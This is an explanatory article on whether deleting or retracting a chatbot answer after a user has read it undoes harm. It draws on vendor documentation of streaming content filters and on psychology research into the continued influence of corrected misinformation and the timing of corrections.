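# Does retracting an AI output after the user has read it undo the harm?

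## How an AI answer is shown and then withdrawn

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still producing it. The companies that run them also run automatic safety checks on the text, and in some services the check finishes only after the user has started reading. If the text fails, the service removes it. Post-display removal means taking all or part of an AI answer off the screen after the user could have read it. The alternative is pre-display blocking, in which the service checks the answer, whole or in pieces, before the user sees it and withholds what fails.

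Someone who has read a wrong or dangerous AI answer may still believe it, repeat it or act on it after it is removed from the screen. No published experiment seems to have measured what stays with people after they read a chatbot's answer and it is then removed. The evidence therefore has to come from related research on corrected misinformation, deleted posts and retracted scientific papers, and from a few tests in which a chatbot misled people and a correction followed.

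404 Media's *Microsoft's AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a Reddit user who asked Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, what "gyatt" means. Copilot produced most of a correct answer, explaining that the word is slang for excitement or admiration, typically at the sight of a large bottom. Then the text stopped mid-sentence and disappeared, and a message replaced it: "Hmm…let's try a different topic. Sorry about that."

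The answer was accurate, and nobody was harmed. The message that replaced it included no mention of an error or a rule, and no indication of which words had led to the removal. The deleted definition is still available because 404 Media published it.

### Streaming, and the check that runs behind it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A service can wait until the answer is complete and send it all at once, or it can stream the answer, showing each piece as the model produces it. According to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, long outputs take time to generate, and streaming lets the user start on the beginning while the model works on the rest.

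Streaming shows users the first text sooner. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, a guide to the chipmaker's software for checking model output, reports a timing test with 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first text arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming on and 3.7 seconds with it off. The test was rough and GPT-4o is now an old model, but users notice a three-second wait.

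Classifiers do the checking. A classifier is a model that scores text for a kind of harm and triggers a block or removal above a set threshold. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes how this works in Azure OpenAI Service, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. The service's main classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the service filters anything rated medium or above. Optional classifiers look for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and for known computer code.

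None of these classifiers tests whether an answer is true, although Microsoft lists a "groundedness" check, still in preview, that compares an answer with documents the developer supplies. A classifier's score indicates that the text resembles, say, violent content, but not whether anything in it is wrong, so a service that removes an answer because of that score has no correction to offer.

In Azure's default streaming mode the service collects a stretch of text, runs the filters on it, and sends it on only if it passes. The user gets the answer in chunks, and the chunk that fails never appears. The asynchronous mode reverses the order:

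1. The model produces a token and the service forwards it to the user's app immediately. Nothing has checked it yet.
2. Behind the stream, the filters work through the text already sent. From time to time the service sends the app a report that contains no new text, only results and character positions, including the position up to which checking is complete.
3. If a filter finds a violation, the service sends an error signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees the signal within a window of about 1,000 characters from the offending content.
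4. The app deals with the text on the screen, or leaves it there. Microsoft "strongly" recommends measures such as redacting it or giving the user other safety information, but the developer has to build them.

In this arrangement, the filter does not remove text the user has already received. If a developer ignores the signal, the answer stops partway and the bad passage stays visible.

Microsoft illustrates the delay with two sample exchanges. In one, a user asks what color is, and the model finishes its short, harmless answer before the last moderation report arrives. A short, harmful answer would also be sent in full before the check was complete. In the other, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service starts streaming them, and the copyright filter then reports a match covering characters 65 to 1,056 of the exchange, all of which the service has already sent.

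An English word and the space after it take up about six characters, so 1,000 characters hold about 170 words. Reading them silently at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute takes about 40 seconds.

The passage takes forty seconds to read, but it may be on the screen for much less time. If a model writes 50 words a second, it produces 170 words in about three and a half seconds, while a user reads about 14. If the app withdraws the text at once, most of it goes unread, unless the user skipped ahead or copied it. Users can read a larger share when the model is slower. Even 14 words can be enough to cause harm, since a drug dose can be stated in fewer.

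Microsoft at first offered asynchronous filtering only to approved, trusted customers, because it might let through some harmful text that the filter would otherwise have stopped (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). It later dropped that restriction and announced the asynchronous filter for all Azure OpenAI customers (Microsoft, *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*).

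### Other companies' arrangements

Amazon offers the same choice on Bedrock, its cloud service for running AI models, where the checks are called guardrails. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the synchronous mode, which is the default, the guardrails hold back one or more chunks of the response and scan them before releasing them. The user waits a little longer but sees only scanned text. In the asynchronous mode, the guardrails scan in the background while the chunks go out immediately, and Amazon warns that the chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan finishes. If the scan finds a problem, the guardrails block later chunks.

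Bedrock's guardrails can mask sensitive information in an answer, but not in asynchronous mode. Masking replaces part of the text before anyone sees it, and in asynchronous mode the user already has the original by the time the scan is done.

Developers can also set the size of the pieces. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default of one guardrail check per 50 characters, or about eight words. NVIDIA's default is a chunk of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. NVIDIA's software also has a setting called "stream_first" that, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify, sends each chunk before applying the checks. It is on by default and was on for the fast timings above. A developer who accepts NVIDIA's streaming defaults therefore gets the late check automatically, whereas Microsoft and Amazon make it an option.

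OpenAI's moderation scores arrive even later. A developer can request them along with a generated answer, but OpenAI supplies them only when the full output is available, even if the answer is streamed. An app that streams can therefore use the scores to withdraw an answer only after it is complete. OpenAI advises developers to review the results before showing the output to a user, which means giving up streaming or adding another check. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so an app that deletes every flagged answer will sometimes delete a safe one.

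Anthropic's classifiers do act while a response is streaming. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that when one intervenes, the developer receives any text already sent, a marker that the response ended in a refusal, and details that name the policy category and give a short explanation. The developer is responsible for writing a message to the user and must also reset the conversation, either by removing or rephrasing the turn that caused the refusal or by clearing the history. Otherwise, the refusals continue. The reset takes the offending turn out of the model's history, but the user still remembers it.

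Checking an answer before displaying it makes readers wait longer, and the check can misjudge unfinished text. But readers have nothing to unlearn from text the check blocks, because they never saw it.

### Ways of taking an answer back

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat after thorough reheating. This is false, because *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium that grows in rice, can leave behind a toxin that survives the heat. The chatbot's operator discovers the error and wants to withdraw the answer. The ways of doing so differ a good deal in what they tell the reader.

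The system can delete the answer and leave a gap, or replace it with a remark about something else. Both are silent deletion, which means removing an answer after it has been displayed without stating what was wrong with it. Copilot's offer of a different topic counts as silent deletion even though it included an apology, because a reader could not learn from it whether the definition of "gyatt" was false, rude or neither. Similarly, the person with the leftover rice sees the answer disappear and finds nothing on the screen to help them decide whether to eat it.

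An answer can disappear without having failed a check. In June 2026, a user of Microsoft's business Copilot reported that each response finished and then disappeared behind an error message (Connell, 2026, *Copilot Immediately Deletes Responses Before Throwing Up, "Something Went Wrong," Error*). Two days later, Demi-N (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, attributed a recent fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat to a faulty code change that had since been fixed. If Connell had encountered the same fault, the deleted answers had nothing wrong with them. Readers who have seen software do this may reasonably not treat a deletion as a warning.

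The service can instead remove the answer and leave a retraction, which is a statement that earlier information is withdrawn or should not be relied on. A retraction can also be issued without removing the text. The person with the rice now has a reason to doubt the answer but still doesn't know which part to doubt. For example, the storage advice may have been wrong and the reheating advice fine.

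Notices in real products tend to give little detail. A study led by the doctoral student Lan Gao, summarised by the University of Chicago, examined the published policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Users often met generic explanations that gave little idea of what had gone wrong. Reddit posts overrepresent annoyed users, so the study can't show how common such notices are. But services clearly could be more specific. Microsoft's test area for developers displays a message with details of the risk that the filter detected and the stage at which it detected it. Even this message describes only a category of harm, so it would not help in the rice example.

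A correction is a retraction that also says what is false and, ideally, what is true instead. If an answer said that reheating makes contaminated rice safe, a correction would say that the toxin survives reheating and the rice should be thrown out. Writing a correction requires knowing the right answer, which a score for violence or self-harm doesn't provide. Some bad answers can't be corrected because they contain no false statements, such as accurate instructions for making a poison.

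Last, the notice may come late. The company reviews old conversations, finds the rice answer and emails the user three days afterwards. The email may be an exemplary correction that states the error, gives the right information and apologises. But by then the rice is gone, and the user may have passed the reheating trick on to a flatmate, who gets no email. A late notice can also leave the original text in the chat history, so the answer is retracted but not removed.

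### Belief, reuse and action

"Undoing the harm" can mean several things, and a retraction may achieve one but not another. It can mean correcting the reader's belief that reheating makes the rice safe. It can mean stopping the reader from reusing the information, for example by telling the flatmate, pasting it into a document or drawing on it in a later decision. It can also mean preventing a harmful action, in this case eating the rice.

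Whether a reader still believes a retracted answer does not determine whether it causes harm. A reader can fully accept a correction an hour after eating a meal based on the answer, when the harm is already done. A reader can also repeat a claim without believing it, as a joke or because it is already in a draft. Psychologists have documented the continued influence effect, the tendency to keep using information in reasoning after it has been retracted. If the answer gave accurate instructions for something dangerous, the reader is right to believe them, and the harm depends only on whether they are later used.

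A study that asks people a day later whether they accept the correction measures only one outcome, so it would be a mistake to treat its result as a measure of harm.

### Measuring how much a retraction undoes

To compare evidence from different fields it helps to have one number. Take any measured outcome and call it Y. It might be the percentage of people who hold a false belief, or who pass it on, or who act on it. Measure Y in three groups that chance alone has put together: people who saw the answer and kept it, people who saw it and then met a retraction, and people who never saw it. The share of harm undone, S, is then

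S = (Y_shown − Y_retracted) / (Y_shown − Y_never shown)

The denominator is the effect of showing the answer, and the numerator is the part of that effect that the retraction undid. An S of 0 means the retraction did nothing, and an S of 1 means readers ended up as if they had never seen the text. S has the same meaning whether high values of Y are good or bad, because the numerator and denominator change sign together.

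In an invented example, 20% of people who never saw the rice answer believe that reheating makes old rice safe. The figure is 60% among those who saw the answer with no retraction and 40% among those who saw it and then got a retraction. The answer raised the false belief by 40 percentage points and the retraction lowered it by 20, so S = (60 − 40) / (60 − 20) = 0.5, and half of the effect remains.

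S can also exceed 1. Suppose the retraction was a full correction that explained the toxin, and only 10% of that group held the false belief afterwards. Then S = (60 − 10) / (60 − 20) = 1.25. This is possible because 20% of the people who never saw the answer were wrong about rice anyway, and a good correction teaches people like them something they would not otherwise have learned. A silent deletion has no obvious way to do this. S can fall below 0 if a removal makes people more convinced than they would have been if the text had stayed up, for instance because they take the deletion for censorship.

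If the answer barely changed anybody's mind, the denominator of S is close to zero, so chance differences between the groups can change S greatly. S is also a share, so it doesn't show the size of the harm. Undoing 90% of a 40-point effect leaves 4 points, which is more than a 3-point effect that is not undone at all.

All three quantities in the formula come from measuring people, not the screen. A service can delete every flagged answer from the screen within seconds, and S could still be anywhere from 0 to 1 or outside that range. S cannot be calculated from the service's logs, because they record the deletion but not what the reader believed, repeated or did next.

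Timing also complicates the measurement. Suppose that, in the group where 40% held the false belief, the text vanished so quickly that half of them never reached the sentence about reheating. Those people would be at 20%, like anyone who never saw it. If the other half read the sentence and the deletion had no effect on them, they would be at 60%. The average would be 40% and S would again be 0.5, although no reader had changed their mind, because the deletion acted as pre-display blocking for half the group. An experiment on removal after reading has to make sure that people have read the passage before it disappears.

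## Why people go on using information they know was withdrawn

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied the continued influence effect, people's tendency to keep relying on information after it has been corrected. In their experiments, people read a false statement, learn a little later that it was wrong, and then answer questions that it would help with if it were true. According to *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide by researchers in the field, the effect often appears even in people who have received a correction and accepted it. Most of these studies don't involve chatbots, but the best of them include the three groups needed to calculate S, the share of harm undone.

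### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Johnson and Seifert adapted the story from earlier research and gave it to University of Michigan students as a booklet of short messages. They reported the experiment in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), but psychologists usually cite the fuller account they published in 1994.

A night guard smells smoke, and a fire engine sets out at 9 p.m. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet off the storage hall. Then a police investigator named Lucas passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. Near the end, Lucas sends a second message saying that the closet had been empty. The storage hall held paper, envelopes, pencils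 and photocopiers, so a reader who accepts the correction no longer has an obvious explanation for the explosions.

The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages, and ten more required inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" A coder who did not know which booklet a student had read counted the answers that relied on carelessly stored paint and gas.

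In the main experiment, 81 students read one of four versions. Some read about the paint and gas and got no correction. Some also got Lucas's second message, which is a bare correction: it identifies the error but leaves the fire unexplained. Others got Lucas's second message and then a report that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which suggests arson. The remaining students read about the rags and drums but never about paint or gas. The average counts per student were:

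| What the group read | Inferences that fit the paint and gas story | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, bare correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, correction, evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

If the arson-only group stands in for people who never saw the claim, the bare correction has an S of (4.32 − 4.14) / (4.32 − 2.10) = 0.08. Adding a different cause to the correction raises S to 0.77.

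The 0.08 is a rough estimate, because the arson-only group had something else to blame and the bare-correction group did not. Johnson and Seifert's other experiment had a comparison group with no evidence of arson. The averages were 3.88 without a correction, 3.40 with a bare correction and 1.13 in the comparison group, which gives an S of 0.17. The bare correction did not make a statistically significant difference in either experiment.

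Most of the students remembered the correction, even those who kept relying on the paint and gas. In the group given only the correction, 95% recalled it, compared with 75% of the group that also read about arson. The mention of arson went with much less reliance on the paint and gas, despite the lower recall.

The direct mentions are more discouraging. Even students given the arson evidence as a better explanation referred to the paint or gas about three times each, as if the materials had been there, and S on this measure is 0.07. The alternative cause changed what students concluded about the fire but did little to stop them repeating the false detail.

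In the other experiment, too, more students used the withdrawn information than said they believed it. When the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, 13% of the 61 students blamed the paint and gas. But 65% referred to those materials at least once with no sign of doubt, so a survey with only the direct question would have missed most of the reuse.

These were groups of about 20 students reading one story. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran four versions of the experiment online, with 476 people in all. Participants could not go back to earlier messages, so the false one had left the screen well before the correction arrived, but they still used it. A bare correction significantly reduced references to the paint and gas in two of the four versions, but not in the other two. A correction with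 evidence of arson did better than no correction both times they tried it, although its advantage over a bare correction was less certain. These results suggest that bare corrections have a small effect in this story and that small experiments will sometimes miss it, so the 0.77 should be read with the same caution.

### Explanations and their tests

One explanation is that a correction that offers no replacement leaves a gap in the reader's understanding. As people read, they build a mental picture of the event, which psychologists call a situation model or mental model. Without the paint and gas, nothing in that picture explains the explosions, and people may prefer a discredited cause to no cause. If so, a substitute cause should help, as the arson evidence did, and false information that explains nothing should be easy to discard.

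Johnson and Seifert tested the second prediction with a version of the booklet in which the closet was empty from the start and the person who raised the alarm managed a shop across the street that sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Later, 80% of these students could say what the shop sold, but they hardly used it to explain the fire. The 1.13 above is from this group. Remembering the paint and gas was not enough for students to blame them, because the materials also had to be somewhere they could have burned in the fire.

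Connor Desai and Reimers then found a result that doesn't fit this explanation well. Some of their participants read nothing about the closet until the correction, which told them that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. They had never had a chance to use those materials to explain the fire, so they had no explanation to revise. Yet they referred to the materials about as often as people who had read the original claim and then the correction. People who need a cause for an explosion may search their memory for anything explosive and recall "gas cylinders" without recalling that there weren't any. The unexplained explosion would still matter, but it would affect people when they answer the question, even if they hadn't believed the claim earlier.

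In the retrieval-failure explanation, both the false statement and its retraction stay in memory. The false statement comes to mind automatically, but the retraction takes effort to recall, so people sometimes remember only the false statement. If this is the main cause, people who fail to recall the retraction should account for most of the continued use of the false statement, and anything that weakens deliberate recall should increase that use. The 95% recall in Johnson and Seifert's experiment seems to be strong but not conclusive evidence against this, because a student who can report a correction when asked for one may still not think of it while answering a question about fumes.

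Evidence on age is mixed too. Deliberate recall tends to decline late in life, so retractions should work less well on older people. In *The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026), age did not significantly change the effect of retractions on 259 online participants aged 21 to 79, once the researchers allowed for how well people took in the material. But among 143 people aged 56 to 92 tested in person, retractions worked less well at advanced ages.

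Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the gap explanation against the retrieval explanation. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had stopped taking in river water because of dead fish. One named man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. The researchers described each man either as a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or as a blogger with a record of misleading people. Half the participants read each description just before the man's statement. The other half read it only after they had read the statement and answered questions about what they thought was going on. The final test came 45 minutes after the story.

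All the participants knew who the sources were well before the final test. If people weigh the claim against the retraction when they answer, the sources' reputations should have mattered both to the half who knew them while reading and to the half who learned them afterward. They mattered only to the first half. For those people, a credible accuser strengthened the claim's continued influence, and a credible retractor weakened it by about as much. This supports the idea that people form most of their view of an event as they read and later answer from it. Hey and colleagues concede that the other half may have forgotten the descriptions by the time of the test.

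Among people in the experiment who knew the sources early, the views they formed before the retraction helped predict their final answers, even after the researchers accounted for the views they held just after it. The retraction seems to have added a second version of events without erasing the first.

Familiarity is a third possible explanation. Repeated statements are easier to process, so people tend to judge them truer. But if familiarity were the main cause, mentioning paint anywhere in the story should have produced the effect, and it didn't. People also don't necessarily believe what they remember. In *Debriefing works*, researchers showed people fake news stories, explained in detail afterwards that they were fake, and tested them again a week later. People were more likely to report remembering the debunked stories than new fake ones, but they found the new ones more believable.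 Connor Desai and Reimers also cite earlier research in which corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim than when they avoided it. A company that withdraws an answer about rice therefore has little reason to avoid identifying the sentence that was wrong.

The remaining explanation is that people remember the retraction but use the information anyway because it helps them answer the question at hand. *To be continued* tested this explanation against memory failure in six experiments with 1,446 participants. People often relied on misinformation they recognized as misleading, and those who did so knowingly relied on it more overall. They said they used it because it was relevant and useful as an explanation. Warning people in advance or changing the source's credibility did not alter this pattern. After a debriefing, the misinformation's influence fell most among people who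 had identified it as misleading.

People who keep using a statement they call misleading have not forgotten that there is a problem with it, so memory failure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gap explanation fits better. The researchers propose that people trade mental effort against uncertainty. The discredited cause gives them a coherent account with little effort, while giving it up leaves them with unanswered questions.

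Laboratory studies may overstate how often people act on withdrawn information when the result matters to them. A student who still writes "gas cylinders" after the correction loses nothing, and may reasonably think the exercise calls for an answer drawn from the booklet. Someone deciding whether to eat last night's rice has a reason to take the correction seriously. The studies are probably a better guide to careless reuse, such as passing on a half-remembered tip.

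Harm can also survive a correction that people fully believe. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had people read a news article about a fictional fraud, then corrected it for some of them. In two experiments, with 263 and 429 participants, belief in the fraud was easier to reverse than people's conclusions about the accused person's character. The correction dealt with the evidence, and people did not go back to revise what they had concluded from it. Similarly, a reader might accept that reheating doesn't make old rice safe but keep the impression, formed from the same answer, that people fuss too much about leftovers.

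### What the meta-analyses compare

Meta-analyses on this subject, which pool the results of many studies, have produced figures that seem to contradict one another. Much of the confusion is about which groups each figure compares.

Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled data from 6,878 people. They expressed each effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. By convention 0.8 is already a large effect. They reported three:

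- The misinformation effect, d = 2.41 to 3.08, compares people who read only the false claim with people who read neither claim nor correction.
- The debunking effect, d = 1.14 to 1.33, compares people who read only the claim with people who read the claim and a correction.
- The persistence effect, d = 0.75 to 1.06, compares people who read the claim and a correction with people who read neither.

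The debunking effect corresponds to the numerator of S and the misinformation effect to its denominator. Dividing the midpoint of the debunking range by the midpoint of the misinformation range gives an S of about 0.45. Working back from the persistence effect gives about 0.67. The two estimates would agree if all three figures came from the same studies, but they presumably don't. Corrections in these experiments undid very roughly half to two thirds of the effect.

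Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much misinformation still affects people after it has been corrected. The remaining effect was small, a correlation of r = –.05 (equivalent to a d of about 0.1), and barely statistically significant (p = .045). The average reader in these studies ended up almost where they would have been without the false claim.

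That is far less persistence than Chan and colleagues found. The two teams pooled different studies, and an average near zero can also result from combining corrections that fell short with corrections that overshot, as the one in the rice example did (S = 1.25). Without the size of the original misinformation effect in those same 32 studies, r = –.05 cannot be converted to an S.

### The dispute over science misinformation

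In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis of corrections to misinformation about science, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They concluded that the corrections were, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from –0.04 to 0.26. Taken at face value, this result would cast doubt on every kind of retraction.

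The 0.11 figure is an average of two kinds of effect that Chan and Albarracin collected, so it doesn't measure the difference a correction makes. The correction effect is the improvement from before a correction to after it, or between people who did not get one and people who did. The persistence effect is the gap that remains between corrected people and people who never encountered the misinformation. Chan and Albarracin gave the persistence effects a minus sign before averaging them with the correction effects.

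Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares this to a diet. Someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five has made five pounds of progress and fallen five short of the goal. Nobody would average +5 and –5 and conclude that the diet had no effect.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, which appeared in the same journal as the meta-analysis. By their count, 35% of the papers they checked had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that correcting science misinformation has little or no effect.

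Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the pooling. Their main aim was to study which circumstances help or hinder a correction, and combining the two effects gave them far more data for this because only 28% of the experiments had measured both. Each kind of effect also showed signs of publication bias on its own, while the combined set looked more balanced. They said they had never claimed corrections do nothing and had reported a separate correction effect of d = 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50). They rechecked the 52 papers that Butler and colleagues had examined and found that only six called corrections ineffective.

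Chan and Albarracin's definition is coherent and openly stated. Zero means that a correction removed as much of the misinformation effect as it left behind, which is an S of 0.5 in the terms used here. So even if the true value of their combined figure were exactly zero, corrections would have undone half of the effect. Butler and colleagues are right that the word "unsuccessful" leads readers to expect an S of 0.

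Hu, Lu and Yang later reproduced the main results from the original data and code in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*. This shows the arithmetic was sound, but it doesn't resolve the problem, which lay elsewhere.

Simmons separated the two kinds of effect and got d = 0.48 for correction and –0.39 for persistence, which again suggests an S of roughly one half. Simmons also warns readers not to cite either number, because the studies differ so much, and some may be so flawed, that their average has no clear meaning. It is better to read the individual experiments. The same warning applies to the estimates of S from the 2017 meta-analysis. The averages are good evidence that corrections usually reduce the influence of withdrawn information but often don't eliminate it, though they can't predict how a particular notice will affect a particular reader.

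### When the effect disappears

Some individual experiments find no continued influence. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied impressions of people rather than explanations of events. In each of the three experiments, participants read 27 statements about a man named John. Most were neutral, such as that John likes to sing a favorite song in the car. One was damning; in one version, John had an affair with his best friend's wife. The researchers retracted the damning statement for some participants but not for others, and a comparison group read a neutral statement instead.

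Continued influence appeared in one of the three experiments. In the other two, participants discounted the retracted statement completely, so S was about 1. An earlier study by the same group found no continued influence in any of four experiments.

This could be because the facts about John don't form a connected story. Removing the affair leaves nothing unexplained, whereas removing the gas cylinders leaves several explosions without a cause. But the researchers had anticipated this and added a statement that fitted the accusation (John and his wife had seen a marriage therapist), and the effect still appeared only once. The conclusions that van Huijstee and colleagues found so persistent were also about a person's character, so it is unlikely that withdrawn information simply keeps its influence when it concerns events and loses it when it concerns people. Much of the best-known evidence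 for continued influence comes from a handful of invented news stories, and nobody yet knows how widely the effect applies.

### What makes a retraction work better

The best-supported improvement is to replace the false information with true information. In the warehouse experiment, this raised S from about 0.1 to about 0.8. Later results are less dramatic but mostly point the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot about leftovers also has a question to resolve, even though the answer isn't a mystery story. If the answer is simply deleted, the question is open again, and the deleted answer is the one the user remembers. A correction such as "The toxin survives reheating, so throw the rice out" gives the user a true answer to the question.

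Giving reasons also seems to help. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking works best when it includes a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who worked on the 2017 meta-analysis, told the Association for Psychological Science that just labeling something false or briefly explaining why is largely ineffective. But in the meta-analysis, more detailed corrections were associated with larger debunking effects and also with more persistence of the misinformation. Perhaps researchers write more detailed corrections for false beliefs that are harder to change.

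The source of a correction also affects how well it works. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were more successful when they came from the source of the misinformation, and a removal notice in the chat window comes from the service that gave the answer. Hey and colleagues found that a retractor's credibility helped only if people knew about it when they read the retraction. An automated notice need not be less effective than one from a person. The American Psychological Association's statement cites evidence that corrections worked equally well whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or from another user.

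Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections were less effective after a delay, or when people had met the claim several times. In the 2017 meta-analysis, belief in the claim persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons for it. A user who has already explained the reheating trick to a flatmate has probably come up with some. The main advantage of automatic removal is that it is fast enough to usually happen before any of this.

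Most removal notices contain less information than even a bare correction. A notice that an answer "may have been inaccurate" is closest to what psychologists call a post-warning, which tells people that something they have already read was misinformation. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, nobody appears to have tested post-warnings in continued-influence experiments. Those experiments do include bare corrections. Lucas's second message identified the closet and said that it had been empty, yet students who got only that correction drew about as many inferences from the paint and gas as students who got no correction. Copilot's "let's try a different topic" doesn't identify the withdrawn claim, give a reason or supply a replacement.

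## Corrections that come soon after reading, from fact-checks to chatbots

A safety check that runs while an answer streams can flag a passage within seconds. If the service then posted a correction instead of changing the subject, readers would see it much sooner than they see most fact-checks. Researchers have tested corrections this quick, first with news headlines and more recently with chatbots that had just misled someone.

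### True and false tags on headlines

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people 36 headlines from social media. Half were true stories from mainstream outlets, and half were fabrications identified by the fact-checking site Snopes. Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it next to the headline, and some saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

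People who had seen the tags after reading misclassified 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group. Tags shown during reading reduced misclassification by 8.6%. Tags shown before reading increased it by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the other. Tags shown after reading worked best in both experiments, even for headlines that suited the reader's politics.

The researchers think this happens because a late tag works as feedback. Someone who has just rated a headline as accurate has committed to an answer, and learns from the "false" tag that it was wrong. People tend to remember surprising feedback, especially when they were confident in their answer. Someone who sees the tag first hasn't made a guess to correct, and may barely read the headline.

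Withdrawn information may keep its influence because people store both the claim and the correction, then gradually forget the correction. The result fits this explanation better than the idea that people refuse to revise a belief once they hold it. If that refusal were the main problem, the early tags should have worked best, because those readers had nothing to revise.

The 25.3% figure covers both true and false headlines. For false headlines alone, tags shown after reading lowered the average rating by 0.12 points on the four-point scale, and tags shown during reading lowered it by 0.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tags shown afterwards had a clearer advantage with true headlines, which people became more willing to believe. A service that withdraws bad answers doesn't normally mark its good answers as correct, so the small 0.12-point drop for false headlines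 is the more relevant result.

### No group was blocked

This experiment did not test whether seeing a bad answer and then a correction is better than never seeing the answer, because everyone read the false headline, including those who saw "false" beforehand. Of the terms in the formula for S, the share of harm undone, the experiment measured Y_shown and three versions of Y_retracted, but it had no group for Y_never shown.

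An early tag warns readers about a fake headline but doesn't block it. Brashier and colleagues write that ideally people would not see misinformation at all, since seeing a fake headline even once makes it seem truer.

Their participants also had to judge every headline before the late tag appeared. The researchers suspect that people who scroll without assessing what they read form weaker impressions, which would make feedback less effective. The same could be true of someone who skims an AI answer, and silently deleting the answer gives the reader no such feedback.

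Speed may not even help people remember a correction. Brashier and colleagues note that delayed feedback can work better than immediate feedback. People might therefore remember a correction better if it arrived the next morning than if it arrived in three seconds, though the next morning would be too late for the person with the rice.

### Disinformation about the war in Ukraine

In *Timing Matters* (2026), Matej Lorko, Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,066 people to compare corrections given before and after exposure to disinformation. The topic was at first Russia's war in Ukraine, and they later added other political topics, climate and health. Factual corrections after exposure worked more reliably than corrections beforehand, and their effect lasted longer, according to *What Really Works Against Disinformation* from the Prague University of Economics and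 Business. The researchers found no sign that corrections backfired by strengthening the false belief.

*Nie sme kukurica* (2026), a Slovak policy commentary by Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues from the same team, describes two of the experiments. These involved 1,921 people and measured trust in the false claims two weeks after the correction. In the experiment about the war, people who rated the claims and then read a factual rebuttal trusted the claims 6.1 percentage points less than the control group. People who read the rebuttal first and rated the claims straight afterwards trusted them 4.5 points less. In the other experiment, only the health corrections had a clear effect once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. These corrections reduced trust by 8.3 points when they came after the rating and by 5.9 points when they came before it.

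So the late correction's advantage over an early one was between 1.5 and 2.5 points. This is a weaker contrast than Brashier and colleagues found, perhaps because these corrections contained facts and not just a one-word tag.

Another group read the rebuttals but did not rate the claims until two weeks later, and for them the rebuttals had almost no effect. This group is somewhat like people whose chatbot blocked an answer, since they were not asked about the claims in the first session. But in the second session, the researchers presented the claims and asked about them immediately. The result therefore shows that people forget an early warning before they need it, and does not apply to people who never see the claim.

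Corrections given afterwards also made people more skeptical of true statements, but corrections given beforehand did not. In the experiment by Brashier and colleagues, tags shown after the headlines raised belief in the true ones, but those headlines were tagged "true". The Slovak team rebutted disinformation and left true statements alone. An AI service that posts corrections would resemble the Slovak study, because its users would see notices about bad answers and none about good ones, and some might start to doubt both.

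### How quickly corrections fade

Most of a correction's effect can last for a couple of weeks, but some of it usually fades. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes research in which the effects of correcting misinformation often decay within days or weeks.

Forgetting seems to be a large part of this. In an experiment reported in *You don't have to tell a story!*, people scored 81% on a memory test taken immediately and 62% on one taken after a delay, and the corrections did less to reduce the misinformation's influence after the delay. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* cites earlier research on myths in which people returned further towards their old beliefs as more time passed, and older adults did so more than younger ones. In both comparisons, the people who remembered the corrections less well were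 the ones who went back to the myths.

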